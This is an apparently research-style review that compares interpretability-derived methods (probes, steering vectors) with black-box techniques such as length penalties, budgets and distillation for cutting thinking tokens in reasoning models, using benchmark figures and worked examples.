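# How much interpretability adds to the efficiency of reasoning models beyond black-box engineering

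## What is being compared, and what would count as a counterfactual contribution

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model prompted to work step by step writes a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model often writes more than 5,000, according to Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*. A special marker opens the thinking, another closes it, and the final answer follows. The tokens between the two markers are called thinking tokens.

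Thinking tokens are slow and expensive to produce because the model has to run once for every token it writes. Each run needs the token before it, so hardware cannot process output in parallel as it can a long prompt. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that OpenAI bills thinking tokens as output and lets customers set the amount of thinking, and that other providers offer a similar setting. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising this setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. An answer to a problem from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

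Overthinking means spending thinking tokens after further thought has stopped improving the answer. In one hindsight measurement, it accounted for 64.3% of thinking tokens (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*). *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one, from verbose overthinking, where the correct answer stands and the remaining tokens are wasted.

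Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, formalize the decision to stop. At any point in a chain, π is the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to answer now, and Φ is the probability that it is correct if the model continues to its own finish. Stopping raises accuracy only when π is larger than Φ. If each token carries a penalty λ and K more tokens are expected, continuing is worthwhile only when Φ − π is larger than λK. A developer may therefore sensibly stop a chain that would have improved a little. In verbose overthinking, π and Φ are about equal and K is large.

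### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which carry information about what the model has written and what is likely to come next. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each list holds 2,048 numbers. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a second model to turn these lists into English descriptions. The word "answer" appeared in 61.6% of the descriptions taken just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", compared with 22.5% of those taken just before an ordinary next step. The activations therefore differ depending on whether the model has an answer it is about to doubt or is simply carrying on.

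A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought into pieces that each ended in an intermediate answer. They trained a small network to predict, from the last-layer activations at each piece's final token, whether the answer was right. Often a weighted sum of the activations was enough. They then used the probe for early exit, stopping the chain and asking for the answer once the probe's score passed a threshold. This saved up to 24% of tokens without loss of accuracy, compared with letting the same model think in full.

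A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. It is usually computed by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. Suppose, with invented lists of three numbers in place of 2,048, that the average just before "Wait" is (4, 1, 2) and the average before an ordinary step is (1, 1, 3). The difference is (3, 0, −1). Adding it should make the model doubt itself more often, and subtracting it less often. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built such a vector for backtracking, the habit of abandoning one approach and trying another, and used it to increase and decrease how often small models distilled from R1 backtracked. Vitenko used a direction that pushes the model to carry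 on where it would have doubted, and added it at paragraph breaks. Compared with the unmodified model, this cut the tokens generated on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points.

Results like these are why interpretability could be expected to add something to black-box engineering. A simple probe can detect whether the model's current answer is right, yet the model keeps reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys related work that also finds directions in activations for reflection and backtracking. However, training for shorter chains may teach a model to act on the same signal without a probe, which would leave the probe little unnecessary reasoning to cut.

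### Where the line runs

A black-box method uses only inputs, outputs, output probabilities and training rewards, without reading or editing activations on purpose. The last two words are needed because all training changes activations as a side effect. Four black-box techniques come up throughout:

- a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the reward as the response grows longer;
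- budget forcing, which cuts off or extends thinking at a set number of tokens when the model runs (*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) does it by appending "Wait" when the model tries to finish early and by inserting the closing marker when the budget runs out);
- distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, in this case on short chains of thought;
- adaptive thinking, a trained ability to decide whether and how long to think on each request.

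A method is interpretability-derived if it reads or edits activations, or rests on a finding about what they represent. Probes and steering vectors clearly qualify, but several other cases are harder to classify.

Output probabilities are the most contested case, but this comparison counts them as black-box. Using them requires no finding about what goes on inside the model, and developers had them long before anyone trained a probe on a chain of thought. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) instead counts them as grey-box information, in the same class as activations. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) groups probes with DEER, a stopping rule that asks for a trial answer and exits if the model gives the answer's tokens high enough probability, and calls them all methods based on internal states. These classifications have some basis, since a model computes its output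 probabilities from its last-layer activations in one further step.

Such methods can be far from interpretability. The rule that Wang and colleagues propose appends the closing marker after each paragraph of thinking and measures the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it favours one. When the entropy settles, the reasoning stops. This saved 12–22% of tokens without harming accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. The method doesn't need the reasoning model's own probabilities, since Wang and colleagues also stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, by running a small local model over its visible text.

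Some methods use both kinds of signal. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) takes DEER's confidence threshold and adds a condition on attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Only the added condition is derived from interpretability, because it uses the model's internal attention weights. So only the improvement over the threshold alone should count as interpretability's contribution.

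Other methods use a model's internals only during training. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model of about 46 million parameters to score a chain of thought from its activations and attention weights, then rewards a language model partly on that score. The trained models tended to reason more briefly, although among correct answers the score had almost no correlation with length. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) applies an activation direction to a teacher model and evaluates the student that learned from that teacher. Both methods count as interpretability-derived. So does a reward or stopping rule that an interpretability finding suggested, even if the rule itself doesn't use activations. For example, a developer might learn from a probe that the model usually has the right answer by its second attempt,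 then write a reward that penalises every later attempt.

This last convention favors interpretability, because anyone who reads transcripts can see a model write "Wait" several times after a correct answer and could have written the same reward without a probe. Classification alone therefore cannot settle how much interpretability contributed.

### The counterfactual gain

The counterfactual impact of a method is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. For thinking tokens, at a given accuracy A, it is:

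gain(A) = T(black-box methods alone, A) − T(black-box methods plus interpretability, A)

Here T is the lowest average number of thinking tokens at which a developer with those methods reaches accuracy A. Calculating T for every level of accuracy gives the token–accuracy frontier, the best accuracy reachable at each average number of thinking tokens. The gain is the distance between two such frontiers.

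In this invented example, a reasoning model not trained for brevity reaches 80% accuracy with 10,000 thinking tokens per question. A probe that triggers early exit reduces this to 6,000 tokens. Training with a length penalty instead reduces it to 5,000, and adding the probe to the length-trained model reduces it further to 4,750.

| Invented example, all at 80% accuracy | Average thinking tokens |
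|---|---|
| Untrained for brevity | 10,000 |
| Untrained, with probe | 6,000 |
| Trained with a length penalty | 5,000 |
| Trained with a length penalty, with probe | 4,750 |

A paper that compared the probe with the untrained model would report a 40% saving. The saving over the length-trained model is 5%, so the gain in the formula is 250 tokens. The length penalty had already removed most of what the probe removed. If the two methods cut different tokens, the probe might still take 40% off the shorter chains and bring them to 3,000 tokens. An experiment that uses only the untrained model as its baseline cannot measure how much the savings overlap.

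A fair comparison requires equal accuracy, because it is easy to save tokens by giving up correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Vitenko's direction saved 31.3% of tokens and lost 3.05 points of accuracy. A developer willing to lose three points could also have lowered the token budget, so the relevant figure is how many more tokens the direction saves than a lower budget would at the same loss of accuracy. A fair comparison also requires averaging over the same questions at every length. Many published curves plot accuracy only for chains still running at each length, and easy questions finish first. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two correct chains end early and accuracy among the remaining ones falls from 75% to 50%, though no answer has changed. Such a curve can mislead readers into thinking that long reasoning is harmful and that a stopping rule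 works better than it does.

The formula has a precedent in interpretability research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features meant to be human-readable, help to build better probes. The paper simulates a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data, and checks whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods improves results on fresh test data. Across 113 datasets in ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose the added probes 14 times, and average performance fell slightly. Although the practitioner is free to ignore an extra option, the measured gain can be negative because people choose on limited data and sometimes choose wrongly.

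The baseline can also mislead in auditing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked auditing agents to predict the decisions of 720 models with hidden rules. When a model explained itself faithfully, black-box prompting matched or beat every tool that used the model's internals. When explanations were missing or misleading, one family of internal tools added 3 to 5 points. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting an internal tool with what prompting alone would have found.

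### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares methods at a single moment, but black-box methods improve over time. If a probe saves 5% in March and a better length penalty saves the same 5% by June, interpretability contributed three months of savings. At least one sequence in the literature looks like this. In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a probe that saved up to 24%. In September, Wang and colleagues published an entropy rule that saved 12–22% without access to activations. The two teams used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so the figures do not show that the methods are equally good, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier can do better when it generalises well. Still, developers without a probe had a usable substitute within five months of the probe's publication.

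Token savings may also fail to become savings in time and money, because a stopping rule itself uses compute. The entropy check takes about as much as generating one extra token. Rules that ask for trial answers take more, and in one replay by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that took votes among such answers used 3,087 tokens where full thinking used 2,808, and was less accurate. Reading activations in a deployed model can also be difficult, because the largest models run across several machines, which makes it hard to add a component. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, observe that most studies leave latency out of their results, since it depends on the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model. The token saving is therefore usually the only figure available, and it should not be treated as a saving in money.

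### Kinds of evidence

Method experiments show that a technique shortens chains relative to the baseline its developers chose. Direct comparisons run both kinds of method on the same model and questions, and come closest to estimating the gain, provided the researchers tuned both sides with equal care. Ceiling measurements use hindsight to find how many tokens a perfect stopping rule could save, which is an upper bound on what any method can add, black-box or not. Developers' own statements are the only direct evidence about deployed models, though a company may use a technique without mentioning it. Case histories provide evidence about timing and about the disputed claim of capability spillover, meaning that research done for understanding or safety improves general model performance or cost. They depend heavily on judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

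## Methods that work without looking inside the model

Black-box methods are the baseline for any probe or steering vector. On small open models, the better ones remove between half and four-fifths of the output tokens while keeping average accuracy within about two points of the original. Most of the experiments below use the 1.5B and 7B distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on R1's output. The papers count all output tokens, including the final answer, which is usually a small part of the total.

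### Length penalties

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A length penalty changes the score. In its simplest form the reward is

r = correctness − λ·(length/L0)

A length-penalized reward can be written as correctness − λ × length/L0. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is the number of tokens, L0 is a reference length, and λ is the penalty for using L0 tokens. With λ = 0.2 and L0 = 4,000, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.2 × 1,000/4,000 = 0.05, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A model that is right 90% of the time after 2,000 tokens and 93% of the time after 3,000 gets a higher expected reward by stopping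 at 2,000 (0.80 against 0.78). If the extra tokens raise its accuracy from 60% to 70%, it gets a higher expected reward by continuing (0.55 against 0.50).

This is the stopping condition that Zhou and colleagues formalized, with a penalty of 0.00005 per token. Here, though, nobody has to estimate the two probabilities, because the model samples many answers of different lengths and training favours the lengths that received higher reward on questions of that kind.

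The simple length penalty can fail badly. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a correct answer 2 points and subtracted up to 1 point in proportion to length. The model learned to write as little as possible, its outputs were truncated, and accuracy fell to zero. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 5 points did not prevent the collapse. Arithmetic explains at least part of the collapse. If a full-length attempt at a hard question succeeds 30% of the time, its expected reward with 2 points for a correct answer is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, while an immediate wrong answer scores close to 0. Giving up therefore earns more on any question that a full-length attempt would solve less than half the time, or less than a fifth of the time with the 5-point reward.

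Yang and colleagues conclude that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties. Two settings of one formula are a thin basis for that, and several teams have trained with penalties without a collapse. The tendency itself is not a fluke, though. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, also found that a cost proportional to length drives a model towards extremely short responses, and they changed the formula to

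r = correctness − λ·max(0, (length − B)/B)

where B is a token budget. Answers within the budget pay nothing. The price λ also adjusts itself during training: it rises when the average answer exceeds B and falls when the average is below B. If it reaches zero, training continues as if there were no penalty. Finally, λ has a ceiling, which keeps any correct answer from scoring below a wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000 the ceiling is 1, so a correct answer of 3,000 tokens loses at most 0.5 and still beats a short wrong answer.

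On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the 1.5B distilled model with further training on mathematics, LACONIC cut the average answer from 5,176 tokens to 2,462 across four mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. On the 1.5B distilled model itself, length fell from 9,940 tokens to 2,914 and accuracy from 46.7% to 44.6%. Training also capped every answer at about 4,000 tokens. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.5B distilled model with the cap but no length penalty, its answers fell to 4,892 tokens at 44.5% accuracy. The cap alone therefore halved the length, and the penalty accounted for the further drop to 2,914.

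Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER*, a paper from Nvidia, that the formula for the length penalty matters less than the training algorithm. They use a very simple penalty, which gives a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Earlier attempts of this kind lost accuracy, which they attribute to GRPO, the usual training algorithm. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question, and cutting answers off makes these relative scores noisy, so they rescale rewards over the whole training batch. GRPO also ignores any token whose probability has already moved far in one update. The ignored tokens included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning, so they loosened that limit. At the start of training, all 16 sampled answers scored zero for nearly half of the questions, which teaches the model nothing, so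 they drop questions on which every answer scores the same.

With these repairs, the 7B distilled model's average answer fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024 and from 58.2% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the extra training on 40,000 competition-level problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured response time, which few others do. On AIME 2024, the average time per answer fell from 93 seconds to 24 on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

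Two of their other findings bear on interpretability. They tried several more elaborate penalties in the same recipe, and each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none beat the frontier. They also counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" in answers to AIME 2024, and the average fell from 207 per answer to 51. Venhoff and colleagues and Vitenko use activation directions to steer backtracking and self-doubt, but a truncation rule suppressed most of the visible signs of these behaviours without anyone locating them in the model.

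A penalty can also depend on how hard the question is. In a second stage, Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually answered correctly. This shortened the 7B model's answers by another 10%, to 2,167 tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, set a separate limit for each question based on accuracy. If at least 80% of the last round's answers were correct, the limit drops by the gap between the longest correct answer and the median one. For example, if the correct answers were 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens long, it drops by 3,000. If accuracy is below 80%, the limit returns to its maximum. They report answers 65% shorter and accuracy 15% better on the 1.5B distilled model. This works because the longest correct answers to a question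 are two to three times as long as the shortest, so the model can already answer briefly and only has to do so more often. Training took about 1,100 hours of H200 chip time, which is needed only once and which a probe mostly avoids.

Penalties can target particular passages. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) split each chain into chunks and measure how much each chunk raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Most chunks raise it little or not at all. When a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer to the same question, they put most of the penalty on the chunks that contributed least. On the 1.5B distilled model, this cut length from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%.

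A developer can measure this during training because the correct answer is known. At deployment the answer is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues' probe has to estimate something similar from activations. The probe's advantage is therefore limited to deployment. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) used classifiers to decide where to apply a penalty. A classifier that read the text gave the same accuracy as one that read activations, with slightly fewer tokens.

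### Token budgets

A budget gives the user control over length, which a fixed penalty does not. Budget forcing came from s1, an open reasoning model of early 2025. It needs no training, but it often cuts the model off in the middle of an argument. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to keep to a budget instead. They added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

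r = correctness − 0.0003·|n − length|

A correct answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 from its reward. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target length, n, as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns no reward, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter correct answer earns more.

The trained model missed its target length by an average of about 3% on mathematics problems and by 20–40% on subjects outside its training. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model was 20–25 points more accurate than budget forcing applied to its base model. L1-Max also matched a version of the base model that had the same 4,000-token training limit and no budget instruction.

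Later teams found a larger loss of accuracy when they compared L1 with a model free to think at full length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured a fall from 51.1% to 45.4% for L1-Max on DeepScaleR-1.5B. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 73.3% to 67.3% on the 7B distilled model, and from 54.0% to 39.3% on AIME 2024. A limit of a few thousand tokens removes thinking that the hardest problems need. Developers can set larger limits. The Korean company Naver trained HyperCLOVA X THINK on L1's two rewards with budgets up to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

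Yang and colleagues' own method gives the model three problems at once, with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens, and rewards it for correct answers in the right format. It uses no length penalty or instruction to be brief, but spending too many tokens on the first problem leaves too few for the third. The model continues to reason more briefly when it later sees one problem at a time. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tokens fell by 16–32% and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tokens fell by 40–63%, but accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025.

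### Training on short answers

A model can be distilled for brevity on its own short reasoning chains, without a second model. Zhao and colleagues have the model answer each question several times, keep the answers that are correct and under a length limit, and fine-tune it on those. They derive this method from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for anything else. If the rewards aren't rescaled afterwards, answers that score 0 drop out of the update and those that score 1 become more likely, just as in ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers. On the 1.5B distilled model, the average answer went from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 and accuracy from 59.0% to 59.9%. On the 7B model, length went from 8,199 tokens to 2,454 and accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%. Training also needed about half the memory of the reinforcement-learning methods.

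The source of the short chains used for training matters a great deal. In the same comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran TokenSkip, which fine-tunes a model on chains with the less important tokens deleted. Accuracy on the 1.5B model fell to 28.7%, and answers grew to 19,378 tokens. Training a model on text it would never have written itself seems to be a poor way to shorten its answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of their own method's success to its use of the model's current output.

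On-policy distillation is a newer variant in which the student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities the student should have given to each token. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it to prevent overthinking from developing in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and tracked its answers to a fixed set of questions it could already solve at the start. After 400 training steps, its answers were 43% longer than the shortest average length it had reached on those questions while still solving them reliably. Accuracy on such easy questions stayed about level. In a similar set of easy questions, the extra text contained more hesitation words and repeated phrases.

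The cause is how GRPO scores answers. When every sampled answer to an easy question is correct, their relative scores are all zero, so training on that question does nothing to keep answers short. Training on hard questions keeps changing the weights that all questions share, and the habits that help there spread to the easy ones. Wan and colleagues keep ordinary training for unsolved questions, but for solved ones they distil from a running average of the model's earlier versions, which still answered briefly. The excess length fell from 19.0% to −3.7% on single questions and from 31.4% to 13.7% on tasks that take several turns, with equal or better accuracy. If much overthinking is a side effect of training, a developer who controls the training can prevent it.

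### Choosing whether to think

Skipping the chain of thought entirely saves the most reasoning tokens. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, it cut tokens from 2,192 to 383 and accuracy from 96.4% to 91.3%. On AIME problems, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 43.8%. Skipping is therefore tolerable on easy questions but greatly reduces accuracy on hard ones, and adaptive thinking trains the model to tell them apart.

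AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to encourage the model to skip thinking on simpler questions. In Li and colleagues' tests of the 7B version, it halved the average answer length on MATH-500, from 3,743 tokens to 1,825, while accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.8%. On AIME 2025 it saved only 14%, from 11,076 tokens to 9,548, with accuracy unchanged at 37.5%. The model still thinks at length on hard questions, which use most of the tokens. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2024, AdaptThink averaged 10,250 tokens per answer, while their own truncation-trained model averaged 3,230 and was slightly more accurate.

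The saving could be larger in everyday use, where many requests are easier than competition mathematics. Zhu and Li describe a suitable measure, the share of production queries on which a model starts a long chain of thought. Adaptive thinking determines whether a model thinks but not when it stops, so a stopping signal could save more when added to adaptive thinking than when added to a good length penalty.

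### Prompts and stopping rules

The simplest method that needs no training is to ask the model for brevity. Zhao and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for only a few words per reasoning step. On the 7B distilled model, it cut GSM8K answers from 1,701 tokens to 605, but it had little effect on AIME 2025 answers, which use far more tokens and fell only from 14,478 to 14,202.

Stopping rules based on trial answers do better. Dynasor interrupts the model at intervals, asks for an answer, and stops when successive answers agree. DEER, described in the previous section, stops after a single confident trial answer. In tests by Zhao et al. and Cheng et al. across four models, DEER saved 22–27% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9–1.9 points. Those models had not been trained further for brevity, so DEER would probably save less on models that had.

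Confidence rules can fail because models are often confident in wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues designed SABER to address this weakness. Each time the model writes "Wait", SABER asks for trial answers with two prompts. One asks the model to summarize its reasoning and answer, and the other claims that the reasoning was wrong and asks for a corrected answer. If the answers and the model's confidence barely change when it is told it was wrong, SABER ends the reasoning.

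In an invented example, the neutral prompt gives the answers 12, 12 and 15, and the accusing prompt gives 12 three times. Agreement is the overlap between the two sets of answers divided by their union, counting repeats, so here it is 2/4 = 0.5. If average confidence is 0.95 under one prompt and 0.85 under the other, the confidence score is e^(−3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.74. With a weight of 0.7 on agreement and 0.3 on confidence, the total is 0.57. This is below the threshold of 0.95 for Qwen3 models, so the model keeps thinking.

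On Qwen3-8B, SABER used 60.2% of the original tokens and reached 76.0% accuracy, against 75.7% for full thinking. DEER used 73.3% of the tokens and reached 74.7%. Part of SABER's lead may come from tuning. Its weight on agreement was 0.7 for GSM8K and 0.3 for OlympiadBench, the values that scored best on those same benchmarks when Cheng and colleagues varied it. A developer could not choose the weight this way for unseen questions.

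Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of method on the same models and benchmarks, so the methods can be roughly ranked. The figures below are for the 7B distilled model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 8,199 | 73.3% |
| Prompt for brevity (Chain of Draft) | 7,178 | 72.6% |
| Early exit on output probabilities (DEER) | 6,248 | 72.4% |
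| Token limit lowered in stages (ThinkPrune) | 4,188 | 69.7% |
| Length penalty that depends on difficulty (LASER) | 3,660 | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own short answers | 2,454 | 72.8% |
| Training to a requested budget (L1) | 2,356 | 67.3% |

The fine-tuning row reports Zhao and colleagues' own method, which they had more reason to tune than the competing methods. Even so, there is a wide gap between methods that train the model and methods that only interrupt it. LASER, which another team built, uses 41% fewer tokens than DEER and is slightly more accurate. An interpretability method tested on this model should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 2,500 to 3,700 tokens per question.

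### Small models and mathematics problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 39 training-based methods that Zhu and Li list in their 2025 survey, 17 used the 1.5B or 7B models distilled from R1. One exception is AdaCoT, which trained internal models with 15 billion and 150 billion parameters. The distilled models also learned to reason in an unusual way, by copying R1's text without going through its reinforcement learning. Zhu and Li report that models trained by reinforcement learning often keep reasoning when a prompt tells them to skip it, while models fine-tuned on reasoning text comply. A prompt or a forced answer that works on a distilled model may therefore fail on the kind of model that companies deploy.

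Stronger models may also be harder to shorten without losing accuracy. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their recipe to Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, a better reasoner than the 7B distilled model, length fell by 55% but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the loss to the public training problems being too easy for a model of that strength. They recovered the lost accuracy by scaling the weight changes to a quarter of their size before adding them to the original model, but this made answers longer (3,237 tokens instead of 2,735). A large company has harder problems to train on and may avoid the loss, but no experiment described here tests that.

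Small test sets also make the comparisons less reliable. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The 13-point gain that Yang and colleagues report for their Qwen3 model on AIME 2025 amounts to four more problems solved. Papers also run the same method with different settings. On MATH-500 with the 1.5B distilled model, ThinkPrune's answers average 1,546 tokens in Zhao and colleagues' results and 2,332 in Li and colleagues', at similar accuracy, perhaps because the teams used versions trained to different final token limits. That difference is as large as many of the savings that papers on stopping rules report.

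These methods suit mathematics because most of the rewards above depend on a program checking the answer. There is some evidence that shorter reasoning carries over to other subjects. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics and found that they used 44% fewer tokens on general-knowledge and multilingual tests without losing accuracy. For requests with no checkable answer, such as advice or long documents, a developer would need another measure of quality to weigh against length, and an error in that measure could train a model to cut reasoning it needs.

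## Experiments that read or edit activations to shorten reasoning

The interpretability-derived methods for shortening chains of thought are steering and early exit with a probe. Neither changes the model's weights, and most of the reported savings fall between 15% and 60% of tokens at about the same accuracy. The models trained for brevity in the previous section often save more, and none of the steering teams described here trained its model for brevity before steering it. Their results therefore show how much steering saves on models not trained for brevity, which corresponds to the 40% figure in the first section's invented example, not the 5% figure.

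### Steering towards direct reasoning

To shorten reasoning, a team computes the steering vector at one layer from examples of short or direct reasoning and examples of long or reflective reasoning:

v = mean(activations, short) − mean(activations, long)

While the model runs, the team then replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a large α pushes its activations so far from their usual values that its text becomes incoherent.

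*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this recipe to make a model check its work and switch approach less often. It ran the model on 1,000 training problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from, split each chain at its blank lines into "thoughts", and sorted the thoughts by keyword. According to the rules as reproduced in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a thought that starts with "Wait" or contains "let me check" is a reflection, one that starts with "Alternatively" or contains "another approach" is a transition, and everything else is execution. The vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for reflection and transition together. SEAL adds it with α = 1 only at blank lines, because that is where the next thought starts.

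The motivation was that, on MATH-500 questions of equal difficulty, the 1.5B distilled model's wrong answers contained more thoughts than its right ones, and most of the extra thoughts were reflection and transition. This correlation does not show that reflection causes errors, since a model having trouble with a question would also check its work more often.

The SEAL paper is unusually informative because its main baseline is a black-box method that targets the same behaviour. This baseline, a word penalty, lowers the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" just before the model picks its next token, so it changes only output probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and found that one generally worked best. The table gives average token counts, with accuracy in brackets.

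| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled, MATH-500 | 4,526 (67.0%) | 3,340 (76.6%) | 3,154 (78.0%) |
| 7B distilled, MATH-500 | 3,389 (85.8%) | 2,807 (87.4%) | 2,661 (89.4%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 2,113 (90.4%) | 1,966 (89.4%) | 1,716 (91.0%) |
| 7B distilled, GSM8K | 1,142 (88.0%) | 885 (88.6%) | 811 (88.4%) |
| 7B distilled, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 6,856 (44.5%) | 6,065 (46.3%) | 5,974 (51.7%) |

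SEAL saved 19% to 30% of tokens on MATH-500 compared with the unmodified model. Compared with the word penalty, it saved only about 5% more on the two distilled models and 13% more on QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. A developer could therefore have got most of SEAL's saving by reading some transcripts and penalising words like "Wait". Accuracy is a stronger argument for the vector, since it was higher than under the word penalty in four of the five rows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that penalising some reflection words makes other reflection and transition thoughts more common, which steering the activations should avoid.

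A later experiment weakens the accuracy result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SEAL with the model always choosing its most probable next token, a setting in which small models easily get stuck repeating themselves. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran SEAL with random sampling, the more usual setting. Zhenyu Zhang is a lead author of both papers. With sampling, the unmodified 1.5B model scored 84.0% on MATH-500 instead of 67.0%, and SEAL lowered the score to 81.6% while saving 25% of tokens. Much of the original 11-point gain probably came from breaking loops that sampling breaks anyway. On the 7B model, the word penalty now used fewer tokens than SEAL (3,173 against 3,335) and scored higher (92.4% against 91.2%). On AIME 2025, SEAL made the 1.5B model's answers 7% longer.

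### Steering towards a terse style

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) targeted the style of the reasoning rather than particular habits. For each of 50 questions, they collected a long chain of thought from the model itself and a short one from GPT-4o, which they had told to use mostly mathematics and very little English. They fed each question and chain into the model, recorded the activations at the last token, and averaged the differences in activations between the long and short chains. Their method, ASC, adds the averaged vector at every token the model writes. It doesn't require sorting thoughts by keyword, but it does depend on another company's model for the short examples.

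On MATH-500, ASC cut tokens by 61% for the 7B distilled model, 34% for an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and 51% for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy did not fall for any of them. Azizi and colleagues also ran two black-box methods from the previous section, the Chain of Draft prompt and the DEER stopping rule.

| MATH-500 | Unmodified | Chain of Draft | DEER | ASC |
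|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled | 3,984 (88.8%) | 1,852 (88.2%) | 2,143 (89.8%) | 1,543 (89.0%) |
| 8B distilled (Llama) | 3,554 (89.2%) | 3,028 (88.8%) | 2,830 (89.2%) | 2,353 (89.2%) |
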